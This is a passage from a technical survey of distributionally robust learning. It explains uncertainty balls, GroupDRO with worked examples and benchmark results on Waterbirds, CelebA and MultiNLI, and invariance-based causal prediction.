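| Pearson ball, $\delta=0.9$ | 2% | 8% | 14% | 20% | 56% | 7 |
| Weight cap, worst 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 7 |
| Pearson ball, $\delta=4$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

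The weights rise linearly with the loss in a small Pearson ball and exponentially in a Kullback–Leibler ball. The cap gives the worst examples the largest weight it allows and the others none. The last Pearson ball is large enough to put all the weight on the single hardest example, so it gives the same answer as robust optimisation.

### Why a small ball penalises variance and a large one is pessimistic

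The worst-case risks of 5, 6 and 7 in the Pearson rows follow a simple rule. As long as no weight has fallen to zero,

$$\text{worst-case risk} \;=\; \text{average loss} + \sqrt{\delta\times\text{variance of the loss}}.$$

The variance here is 10, so a radius of 0.1 adds exactly 1. Reweighting changes the average loss by the average of $(r_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the ordinary average loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most $\sqrt{\delta\times\text{variance}}$, and weights that increase linearly with the loss reach this maximum. Kuhn and colleagues prove a general version, and the bound itself holds at any radius.

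Training with a small ball therefore favours predictors whose losses are similar across examples. A predictor with a loss of 4.5 on all five examples has a higher average loss than the predictor in the table, but reweighting the examples can't raise its risk, and its worst-case risk is lower when $\delta$ is above 0.025.

A very small ball has a good statistical justification. An average over $N$ examples typically misses the true risk by about $\sqrt{\text{variance}/N}$, and a radius proportional to $1/N$ adds a margin of roughly the right size to cover this error. But Hu and colleagues point out that this use of the ball assumes the test distribution equals the training distribution. Guarding against a new domain requires a radius that stays fixed as data accumulate, and a pooled training set doesn't show how large that radius should be.

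A large radius is hard to justify. A Pearson ball of radius $\delta$ contains every distribution obtained by keeping a fraction $1/(1+\delta)$ of the data and discarding the rest. At $\delta=1$, the learner must prepare for a domain made up of whichever half of the examples its own predictor handles worst. That half will include the blurred pictures, the wrong labels and the cases that nobody could predict. A real domain, such as a hospital, is unlikely to consist of exactly the cases that a model gets wrong.

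### Moving the points

These balls have the opposite fault too. They only reweight what is already in the training data, so if no training picture shows a cow on a beach, no weight can produce one. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance can include new examples. Kuhn and colleagues explain the idea with two piles of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to shovel one pile into the shape of the other. If $d(x,x')$ is the distance between two points and $\pi$ is a plan that specifies how much probability to move from each point to each other point, then

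$$W_p(P,Q) = \min_\pi \Big(\int d(x,x')^p\, d\pi(x,x')\Big)^{1/p},$$

and the uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\rho$.

To compare this with reweighting, put the five examples on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the loss be the distance from zero. With $p=1$ and $\rho=1$, the points may move by one unit on average. Moving every point up by one unit raises the average loss from 4 to 5, and so does moving only the last point from 10 to 15, which creates a loss of 15 that no training example had. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus $L\rho$, so a Wasserstein ball penalises a predictor whose loss rises steeply near the data.

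This suits small disturbances, and Hu and colleagues mention protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model. It suits a change of domain only if $d$ reflects how domains differ. Replacing a whole pasture with sand is a large change when measured pixel by pixel, and a ball large enough to include it will probably also include a picture in which a camel has replaced the cow.

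### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues found a more basic problem with f-divergence balls in classification. They prove that, under the 0-1 loss, a predictor whose worst-case risk is below 1 has a lower worst-case risk than another predictor exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate. Minimising worst-case risk then selects the same classifier as minimising ordinary error, even though the worst-case objective was meant to prepare the classifier for a different distribution.

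This is because the loss takes only two values. The worst-case weights move probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and it makes no difference which examples are misclassified. In a Pearson ball with $\delta=0.5$, any classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case risk of about 31%, and any with a 20% error rate has a worst-case risk of about 48%. A larger ball raises both risks without changing their order, until they reach 100%.

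In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss, but much of the result still holds. For common substitutes such as the logistic loss, Hu and colleagues show that if the predictor can be any function and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training has a solution that classifies just like the best classifier for the training distribution. For limited models with a single numerical output, they show that any solution robust training settles on is one that ordinary training could also settle on with a steeper loss, which gives badly misclassified examples more influence. The two methods can then produce different classifiers, but the difference doesn't come from any information about new domains. In their experiments with linear models, robust training often did worse. On one set of satellite images, its error was 30.8% with a Kullback–Leibler ball, compared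 with 25.2% for ordinary training, and they suspect that it was too sensitive to outliers.

They trace the failure to the freedom of the weights. Each example's weight can move independently of every other's, so the worst case always consists of whatever the predictor gets wrong. Their remedy is to divide the data into groups and let only the proportions of the groups change. Every example in group $z$ then has the same weight $w_z$, and for a small Pearson ball the worst-case risk becomes

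$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_z p_z\,(R_z - R)^2},$$

where $p_z$ is the share of group $z$, $R_z$ the risk in it and $R$ the overall risk. The penalty now falls on differences between groups, and differences within a group cost nothing.

This can reverse the choice between two classifiers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 90% of pictures have a common background and 10% a rare one. Classifier A is always right on the common background and always wrong on the rare one, so its error is 10%. Classifier B is wrong 12% of the time on both. With free weights and $\delta=0.5$, A has the lower worst-case risk (31% against 35%), as it has the lower risk in ordinary training. With weights on the two groups only, A's worst-case risk stays at 31%, because A is wrong on every picture in one group and none in the other. B's falls to 12%, because its error rate is the same in both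 groups, so B now has the lower worst-case risk.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, grouping examples by class, and on four of them also by finer subcategory. Restricting the shift to groups gave a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually a higher ordinary error. On a dataset of letters grouped by class, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5% and the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. However, the test used the same groups and radius as the training, so these results confirm only that the method reduces the error it was designed to minimise. Whether a future shift will change only the proportions of the groups depends on how the groups are defined. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping examples by when and where they were collected, which comes close to treating each domain as a group. GroupDRO removes the radius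 and allows every mixture of the groups.

### Groups as distances between points

Free reweighting and reweighting by group look like different kinds of uncertainty set, but in November 2026 Chen and colleagues derived both from one formulation based on transport. They were working on a different problem, in which the available data and the decision belong to different spaces. One of their examples is a policymaker in a pandemic who has data on a social network but needs the network through which the disease spreads. An ordinary Wasserstein distance is of no use there, because there is no natural cost of moving a point from one network to the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the distances within each space instead. Given a plan $\pi$ that matches target points $x_i$ to source points $y_k$, the mismatch is

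$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\big(d_X(x_i,x_j) - d_Y(y_k,y_l)\big)^2\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl},$$

and the uncertainty set contains every distribution on the target points for which some plan keeps the mismatch at or below $\rho^2$.

To recover the group objective, Chen and colleagues take training data in groups of $n$ examples each and set the distance between two examples to 1 within a group and 2 across groups. The source is a uniform distribution on $n$ points, all at distance 1 from one another. Because the radius is zero, the set contains only uniform distributions on $n$ examples that are also all at distance 1 from one another. Only a complete group meets that condition, so the maximum over distributions is the maximum over groups. If all examples are instead at distance 1 from one another, any $n$ examples qualify, and the problem becomes the conditional value at risk.

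Suppose six examples fall into two groups, with losses of 1, 2 and 9 in one and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. If all the distances are 1, there are 20 possible sets of three, and the worst has an average loss of 6.67. If the distance across groups is 2, only the two groups remain as possible sets, and the worse has an average loss of 5.

The derivation requires groups of equal size and a radius of zero. The user has to write the groups into the distances, so the derivation doesn't help in choosing them. A positive radius could admit distributions that split the groups, which might be useful when the labels are doubtful, but Chen and colleagues' experiments concern clustering and placing centres on a graph. Computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so they solve a relaxed problem that gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk.

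## Minimising the largest loss over known groups

GroupDRO drops Hu and colleagues' limit on changes in group proportions and trains the model for every mixture of $m$ known groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) worked out how to make this work with large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and much of the later research on worst-group training builds on their paper.

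People who build a model often know which correlation to distrust. For example, someone building a model to classify bird photographs knows that the background may mislead it, so they can label each training picture by both the kind of bird and the background. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. The model doesn't take the group label as an input, so nobody has to supply it when the model is in use.

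### Every mixture of the groups

Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the distributions of the groups and $R_g(f)$ the risk of predictor $f$ in group $g$. The uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal Q = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_g q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

This set is infinite, but the worst distribution in it is always a single group. For any mixture $Q$ with weights $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \sum_g q_g R_g(f) \;\le\; \max_g R_g(f),$$

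because an average can't exceed its largest term, and the mixture that puts all its weight on the worst group reaches the bound. GroupDRO therefore minimises $\max_g R_g(f)$.

If a model has an error of 10% on its worst group, it has an error of at most 10% in any future population made up of the same groups, whatever their proportions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the set of such populations is wide in the directions where there is reason to expect a shift and narrow in all others, which is impossible for a ball around the training distribution. In their bird data, waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training pictures. A Pearson ball would need a radius of about 85 to include a population of only those 56, and it would then include every other selection of 56 pictures. Sagawa and colleagues also point to shifts that people can describe in advance as groups, such as differences between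 laboratory batches in biology or between patient populations in medicine.

The bound holds only for mixtures of the training groups. If the groups are hospitals, it covers a new hospital whose patients resemble a mixture of the old hospitals' patients (interpolation), but not a hospital outside every such mixture (extrapolation). It also assumes that each group's distribution stays the same after training.

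### Updating the weights and the model together

Computing every group's loss on all the data before each change to the model would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead treat the problem as a game like Wald's, in which one player chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ and the other chooses the weights $q$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\; \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta).$$

The weights start out equal, and each step of the algorithm has three parts.

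1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example, multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on that example, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. The second part, called exponentiated gradient ascent, keeps every weight positive and increases a group's weight at a compounding rate while its loss stays high.

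This invented example shows two steps of GroupDRO. The model predicts a single number $\theta$, and the loss is the squared error. In group A every label is 0. In group B half the labels are 1 and half are 3. The risks are $\theta^2$ in A and $(\theta-2)^2+1$ in B. If A supplies 90% of the data, ERM chooses $\theta = 0.2$, with risks of 0.04 in A and 4.24 in B. GroupDRO starts from $\theta = 0.2$ with both step sizes at 0.1. It first draws a label of 3 from group B and then an example from group A.

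| Step | Example | Loss | Weight of A | Weight of B | $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 1 | B, label 3 | 7.84 | 0.313 | 0.687 | 0.584 |
| 2 | A, label 0 | 0.34 | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.547 |

In two steps the larger of the two risks falls from 4.24 to 3.11. Its minimum is 1.56, at $\theta = 1.25$, where the two groups have equal risk.

The weights $q$ correspond to Wald's least favourable prior, with groups in place of states. If B has weight $w$, the lowest weighted risk over all $\theta$ is $5w - 4w^2$. This is largest at $w = 0.625$, where it equals the minimax risk of 1.56. The least favourable weights are therefore 0.375 and 0.625. In a problem like this one, the average of $q$ over many steps approaches these weights if the step sizes are suitable. GroupDRO thus computes the prior during training, whereas Wald needed it mainly for his proofs.

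Group B gets the larger weight only because its labels contain noise that no model can remove. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) object to this weighting in medical data and minimise the largest regret rather than the largest loss.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall from the best achievable worst-group risk satisfies

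$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g R_g(\bar\theta) - \min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt T}\,\sqrt{10\,(D^2G^2 + L^2\log m)},$$

where $D$, $G$ and $L$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 153,000 steps, and with eight groups it takes about five times as many.

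The proof requires the loss to be convex in $\theta$, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition but neural networks do not, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments that made the method popular. In practice the algorithm was stable and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues sometimes saw instability in an earlier method, which trained only on the group with the largest loss at each step.

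Work from 2026 partly loosens both limits, the slow rate and the need for convexity. For linear regression, *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) replaces the gradient step with solving a system of linear equations. Halving the error then multiplies the number of steps by about 1.6 instead of four, though each step takes more computation. The number of steps also grows only as the cube root of the number of groups, and stops growing once there are more groups than independent features.

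Without convexity, the guarantees are much weaker. *Differentially Private Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that simply alternating the two players' gradient steps need not converge to an optimum. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove that a modified method reaches a point where neither player can gain much by a small move. The worst-group risk at such a point may still be far above the lowest possible. For smooth losses and a continuing stream of data, halving the tolerance can require 64 times as many sampled gradients. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives a method that provably converges on a nonconvex problem, but the model is a single artificial neuron.

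### Three datasets with a rare group

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on three classification tasks, each with an attribute that usually goes with one of the labels.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Suspect attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
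| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | A negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where a sentence with a negation follows |

They built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests), with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. The other three groups contain 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 184 landbirds on water. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. In MultiNLI, the crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" or "nothing" when writing a contradiction, so a model can score well by looking for those words.

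The test sets contain the same groups as the training sets, so the experiments measure how well GroupDRO protects against a change in group proportions, which is what it is designed to do. They give little evidence about how it performs on a new kind of domain.

Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet50, a standard image network, for the two image tasks, and from a pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, for MultiNLI. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst test group, first with ordinary settings and training to convergence, then with two forms of regularisation.

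| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: GroupDRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: GroupDRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

At convergence GroupDRO made no difference on CelebA, although it trains directly on the worst group's loss. Both GroupDRO and training on the average loss had fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the blond men. Because the loss is never negative, an average of zero over the training data means that the loss is zero on every example, and so in every group. A model with zero training loss therefore minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss.

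An almost perfect fit has nearly the same effect, because a group's loss can't exceed the average loss divided by the group's share of the data. The smallest Waterbirds group is 1.2% of the training set, so an average loss of 0.0001 keeps the loss in every group below 0.009. The weights $q$ then multiply gradients that are close to zero.

The remaining gap between training and test accuracy is small on average but very large in the rare group. GroupDRO's objective does not measure this gap because it contains only training losses.

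Sagawa and colleagues closed much of this gap by preventing the network from fitting every training example. They either raised the usual penalty on the sum of squared parameters to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its default strength, or stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences. The network then has to misclassify some training examples, and which ones depends on the objective. On CelebA with early stopping, worst-group training accuracy was 14.2% for ERM and 85.1% for GroupDRO. Worst-group test accuracy was 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO's average test accuracy was lower, at 91.8% against 94.6%.

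The comparison with 25.0% overstates GroupDRO's advantage, because early stopping makes ERM worse. With its settings tuned for the worst group, ERM reached 47.8%, still about 41 points behind a tuned GroupDRO. Zero loss also doesn't fully explain the results. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO was 17 points ahead at convergence, presumably because many networks fit the training data and the weights influence which one training finds. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped; stronger penalties didn't.

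GroupDRO now seems less dependent on heavy penalties. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems*, repeated the CelebA comparison and got almost the same result, 42.0% for GroupDRO with the default penalty and 85.4% with a strong one. They then added a term that pulls $q$ towards equal weights, and set its strength using the losses on a validation set. This gave 86.1% with the default penalty, but average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.1%. Their method also trains the network's feature layers on the worst group's validation loss, and only the final layer on the training data. Ordinary GroupDRO uses validation data only to choose settings, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than the learned weights.

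### An allowance for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance to each group's training loss that depends on its number of examples $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

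The constant $C$ is chosen on validation data, and $C=2$ worked best for Waterbirds. The allowance is then 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm treats the waterbirds on land as the worse-off of these two groups until their training loss is about 0.23 lower than that of the landbirds on land. The same term would have no effect in ERM because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

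Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps differed less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The form $1/\sqrt n$ comes from general theory about how overfitting depends on sample size, and it may not fit a particular network. At $C=4$, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

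### Fixed weights and adaptive weights

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often and otherwise train as usual. In the example with groups A and B, equal weights give $\theta = 1$ and risks of 1 and 2, so the larger risk is 2, compared with 1.56 under GroupDRO. Weights of 0.375 and 0.625 would give the same $\theta$ as GroupDRO.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the loss is continuous and convex and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact. Under these conditions the minimum and maximum can be swapped, so the minimax model also minimises the ordinary risk under some fixed mixture of the groups. This is Wald's result that a minimax rule is a Bayes solution for the least favourable prior. Knowing that the weights exist is of limited practical help because finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

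Without convexity, there may be no weights for which weighted training selects the minimax model. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points, and three candidate models are enough to reproduce the argument. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third is the minimax choice. But for any pair of weights that sum to 1, one point has a weight of at most one half, and the model that fails only on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Weighted training therefore never selects the third model, whose weighted loss is always 0.6. Wald could have avoided the problem by tossing a coin between the first two models, which gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each point, but someone who deploys a single network can't do this.

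To measure the practical effect, they tuned all three methods over the same penalties and stopped each run where worst-group validation accuracy was highest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
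| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the image tasks most of the improvement over ERM comes from giving the rare groups more weight at all. The remaining lead on Waterbirds is 3.4 points, and GroupDRO had the size allowance to help it there, which was worth 5.9 points in the earlier comparison. MultiNLI is better evidence for adaptive weights, because Sagawa and colleagues did not use the allowance on it and GroupDRO still led by 13 points. They think that equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group there. (The case for ordinary pooled training rests partly on later experiments with simple balancing.)

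The adaptive weights $q$ may also collapse onto a single hard group when the dataset is small and $\eta_q$ is large, as *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports for chest CT scans. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training examples. A penalty for moving away from equal weights prevented the collapse.

Privacy protection can cancel the group weights. Differential privacy requires that the trained model hardly depend on any one person's record, so the usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds noise. Giving the four Waterbirds groups equal weight would require each waterbird on land to have about 21 times its ordinary influence, and clipping may remove most of that. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) instead includes more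 examples from high-weight groups in each batch and adjusts the maximum length to keep the privacy guarantee. On a CelebA task where the model predicts gender, this method's worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 28.3% for weighting the gradients before clipping, 16.7% for standard private training and 34.0% for the best of the other methods. The guarantee protects a person's features and label but not their group membership, and a very small group can still have too little influence.

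### Where these scores stand now

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still counts Waterbirds and CelebA among the widely used benchmarks, but a score of about 91% on Waterbirds no longer sets GroupDRO apart. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for GroupDRO and 92.3% for a method that retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network. On MultiNLI, part of the old difficulty came from BERT. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a much higher worst-group accuracy with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model.

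GroupDRO's score depends on having group labels for validation as well as training. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set with balanced backgrounds and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier without one. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, and GroupDRO reached 82.2% on the worst group, compared with 74.9% for ERM. General-purpose models not trained on the task did even worse. Qwen3-VL, which takes images and text, got 70.6% on its worst group even when instructed to ignore the background.

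Roder and Schweighofer also removed both rare groups from the training data. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6%, below ERM's 33.4%, because no mixture of landbirds on land and waterbirds on water contains a waterbird on land. They reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% by cutting the birds out and pasting them onto other backgrounds, which created the missing groups. They had to know that the background was irrelevant, and they labelled the bird and the background in 287 pictures, but they needed no picture of a bird on the wrong background.

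GroupDRO can also perform poorly when the distribution shifts within a group. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, tested this kind of shift instead of the usual change in group proportions, because established methods now perform about equally well on the usual test. They altered CelebA so that the blond men wore no glasses in the training and validation data and all wore glasses in the test data. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%. An extended version that also lets each example move a limited distance in the network's internal representation reached 72.4%, and their own method, which learns those distances from validation losses, reached 82.8%. With all the distances set to zero, their method still reached 77.0%, so most of its gain over GroupDRO came from using validation data rather than from a larger uncertainty set.

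## Searching for a predictor that is optimal in every domain

Supporters of invariance want a predictor that works even in domains that are not mixtures of the training domains, where GroupDRO offers no protection. They compare the training domains to find which relations are stable and build the predictor on those. They expect it to work in other domains because of an argument from causal inference.

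### Causes keep their link with the label

Suppose a hospital predicts lung disease from how many years a patient has smoked, a cause of the disease, and from a scanner reading, an effect of it. If another hospital uses a different scanner, the same reading may correspond to a different risk of disease, but smoking should still harm lungs in the same way.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They assume that some set $S$ of the input variables satisfies

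$$Y^e = \mu + \gamma\cdot X^e_S + \varepsilon^e$$

in every domain $e$. The inputs may have any distribution. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of $X^e_S$. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of $Y$ form such a set as long as the domains differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$. (An intervention replaces the mechanism that sets a variable, for instance by holding it at a fixed value.)

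Invariant causal prediction fits a regression on each subset of the variables and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all domains. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes the test. The set of true causes passes with high probability, and whenever it does, every variable the method keeps is a true cause. The method does not require knowing which variables the interventions changed.

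Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switch off genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies much more in the experimental data than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Once the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant.

If all the domains are identical, many different subsets can pass, and they may have no variable in common. In that case the method, which is cautious by design, returns nothing. This is sensible for a scientist looking for causes but useless for prediction. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) therefore selects the passing subset with the lowest validation error. With identical domains, this method uses all the variables. The chosen subset may include variables that are not causes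 but whose link with the label happened to stay constant in training.

### When predicting from the causes is minimax

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also connected invariance to Wald's rule. Let $f^*$ predict the average label given the variables in $S$, and let $E$ contain every domain in which the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$ is unchanged, subject to a technical condition on the distributions. They proved that, under squared error, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk over $E$ than $f^*$.

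The proof uses one construction. Take any domain $e$ in $E$ and build a second domain $e'$ that keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ but makes all the other variables independent of both. The other variables are pure noise in $e'$, so nothing beats $f^*$ there. Since $f^*$ ignores those variables, its risk in $e'$ is the same as in $e$. For any rival predictor $f$, then,

$$\max_{E} R(f) \;\ge\; R_{e'}(f) \;\ge\; R_{e'}(f^*) \;=\; R_e(f^*).$$

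This holds for every $e$, including the domain where $f^*$ does worst, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least that of $f^*$.

The result needs two conditions about domains that the learner hasn't seen. One is that the relation between $X_S$ and $Y$ also holds in the new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data can test this relation only across the training domains, so the learner has to assume that it holds in a new one. (They also assume that the relation is linear in their main treatment, but they prove a nonlinear version of the theorem.)

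The other condition is that $E$ contains $e'$. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, point out that the proof depends on this condition and replace it with a more general one, which they call controllability. Let $h(X)$ be any feature whose relation to the label is the same in all domains, including a nonlinear feature of an image. Controllability requires that, for every domain in $E$, $E$ also contains a modified version in which the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once $h(X)$ is known.

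They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog on grass. A studio could reproduce the wind and lighting and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer carry information, so a predictor based on the animal's appearance is minimax if $E$ includes such studio pictures. If $E$ contains only animals photographed in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and ignoring it is a mistake. If $E$ includes total darkness, the animal's appearance is no longer a stable predictor of the label either, and the problem has no reasonable solution.

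Regression on the causes is therefore minimax only over a large enough set of domains. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) make the same point about bounded interventions in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. Regression on the causes is unaffected by any intervention on the inputs, but if the interventions are limited in size, another predictor may have a lower worst-case risk.

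Invariance can also reduce average error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider a label $Y$ with some stable causes and one effect $Z = \gamma Y + \text{noise}$, where the coefficient $\gamma$ is drawn at random for each domain. If $\gamma$ has mean zero, regression on the causes alone has an expected error in a new domain at least as low as pooled regression on the causes and the effect. If the mean is not zero, the proof also requires $\gamma$ to vary enough between domains. When $\gamma$ is nearly constant across domains, pooled regression may do better.

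### A cause, an effect and two training domains

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example to compare the approaches. The data come from three equations, where $N(0,v)$ is normal noise with mean zero and variance $v$:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training domains have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The task is to predict $Y$ with a rule $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ under squared error.

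Substituting the equations into the error $Y - a_1X_1 - a_2X_2$ leaves three independent terms. $X_1$ has the coefficient $1-a_1-a_2$, the noise in $Y$ has $1-a_2$, and the noise in $X_2$ has $-a_2$. The risk is therefore

$$R(a_1,a_2) = \sigma^2\big[(1-a_1-a_2)^2 + (1-a_2)^2\big] + a_2^2.$$

Within one domain, the weights $a_1 = 1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $a_2 = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ give the lowest risk. Both change with $\sigma^2$, as does the coefficient in a regression on $X_2$ alone. A regression on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every domain, so it is the invariant rule.

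The risk never falls as $\sigma^2$ grows, so it is always at least as high in the second domain as in the first. The minimax rule, which minimises the larger training risk, is therefore the best rule for $\sigma^2=20$, with $a_2 = 20/21$. The last column of the table adds a test domain in which the effect is reversed, so that $X_2 = -Y + N(0,1)$.

| Rule | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=10$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=20$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=10$, $X_2$ reversed |
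|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, equal data from both | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.957 | 73.6 |
| Minimax over training domains | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.930 | **0.952** | 75.3 |
| Invariant | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | **10** |

The invariant rule's worst training risk is 21 times that of the minimax rule. The minimax and pooled rules have low training risks because they rely almost entirely on the effect, and they fail when it reverses. The minimax rule guards against the worse training domain, but this gives no protection against the reversal. It puts slightly more weight on $X_2$ than pooling does, because $X_2$ is most useful where $\sigma^2$ is large.

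Arjovsky and colleagues let $E$ contain any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, including one that sets $X_2$ to a million. Any rule with $a_2\neq 0$ can then have arbitrarily large risk, and the invariant rule is the only one whose worst-case risk is finite. The noise in $Y$ must stay below some limit, or no rule would have a finite worst-case risk.

This example's support for invariance depends on which equation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the minimax rule works well between the two training variances, while the invariant rule works at every variance. This understates how well the minimax rule does when only $\sigma^2$ changes. In that case, the invariant rule has the lower risk only when $\sigma^2$ is below about 0.91, and at $\sigma^2 = 100$ its risk is 100, compared with 1.13 for the minimax rule.

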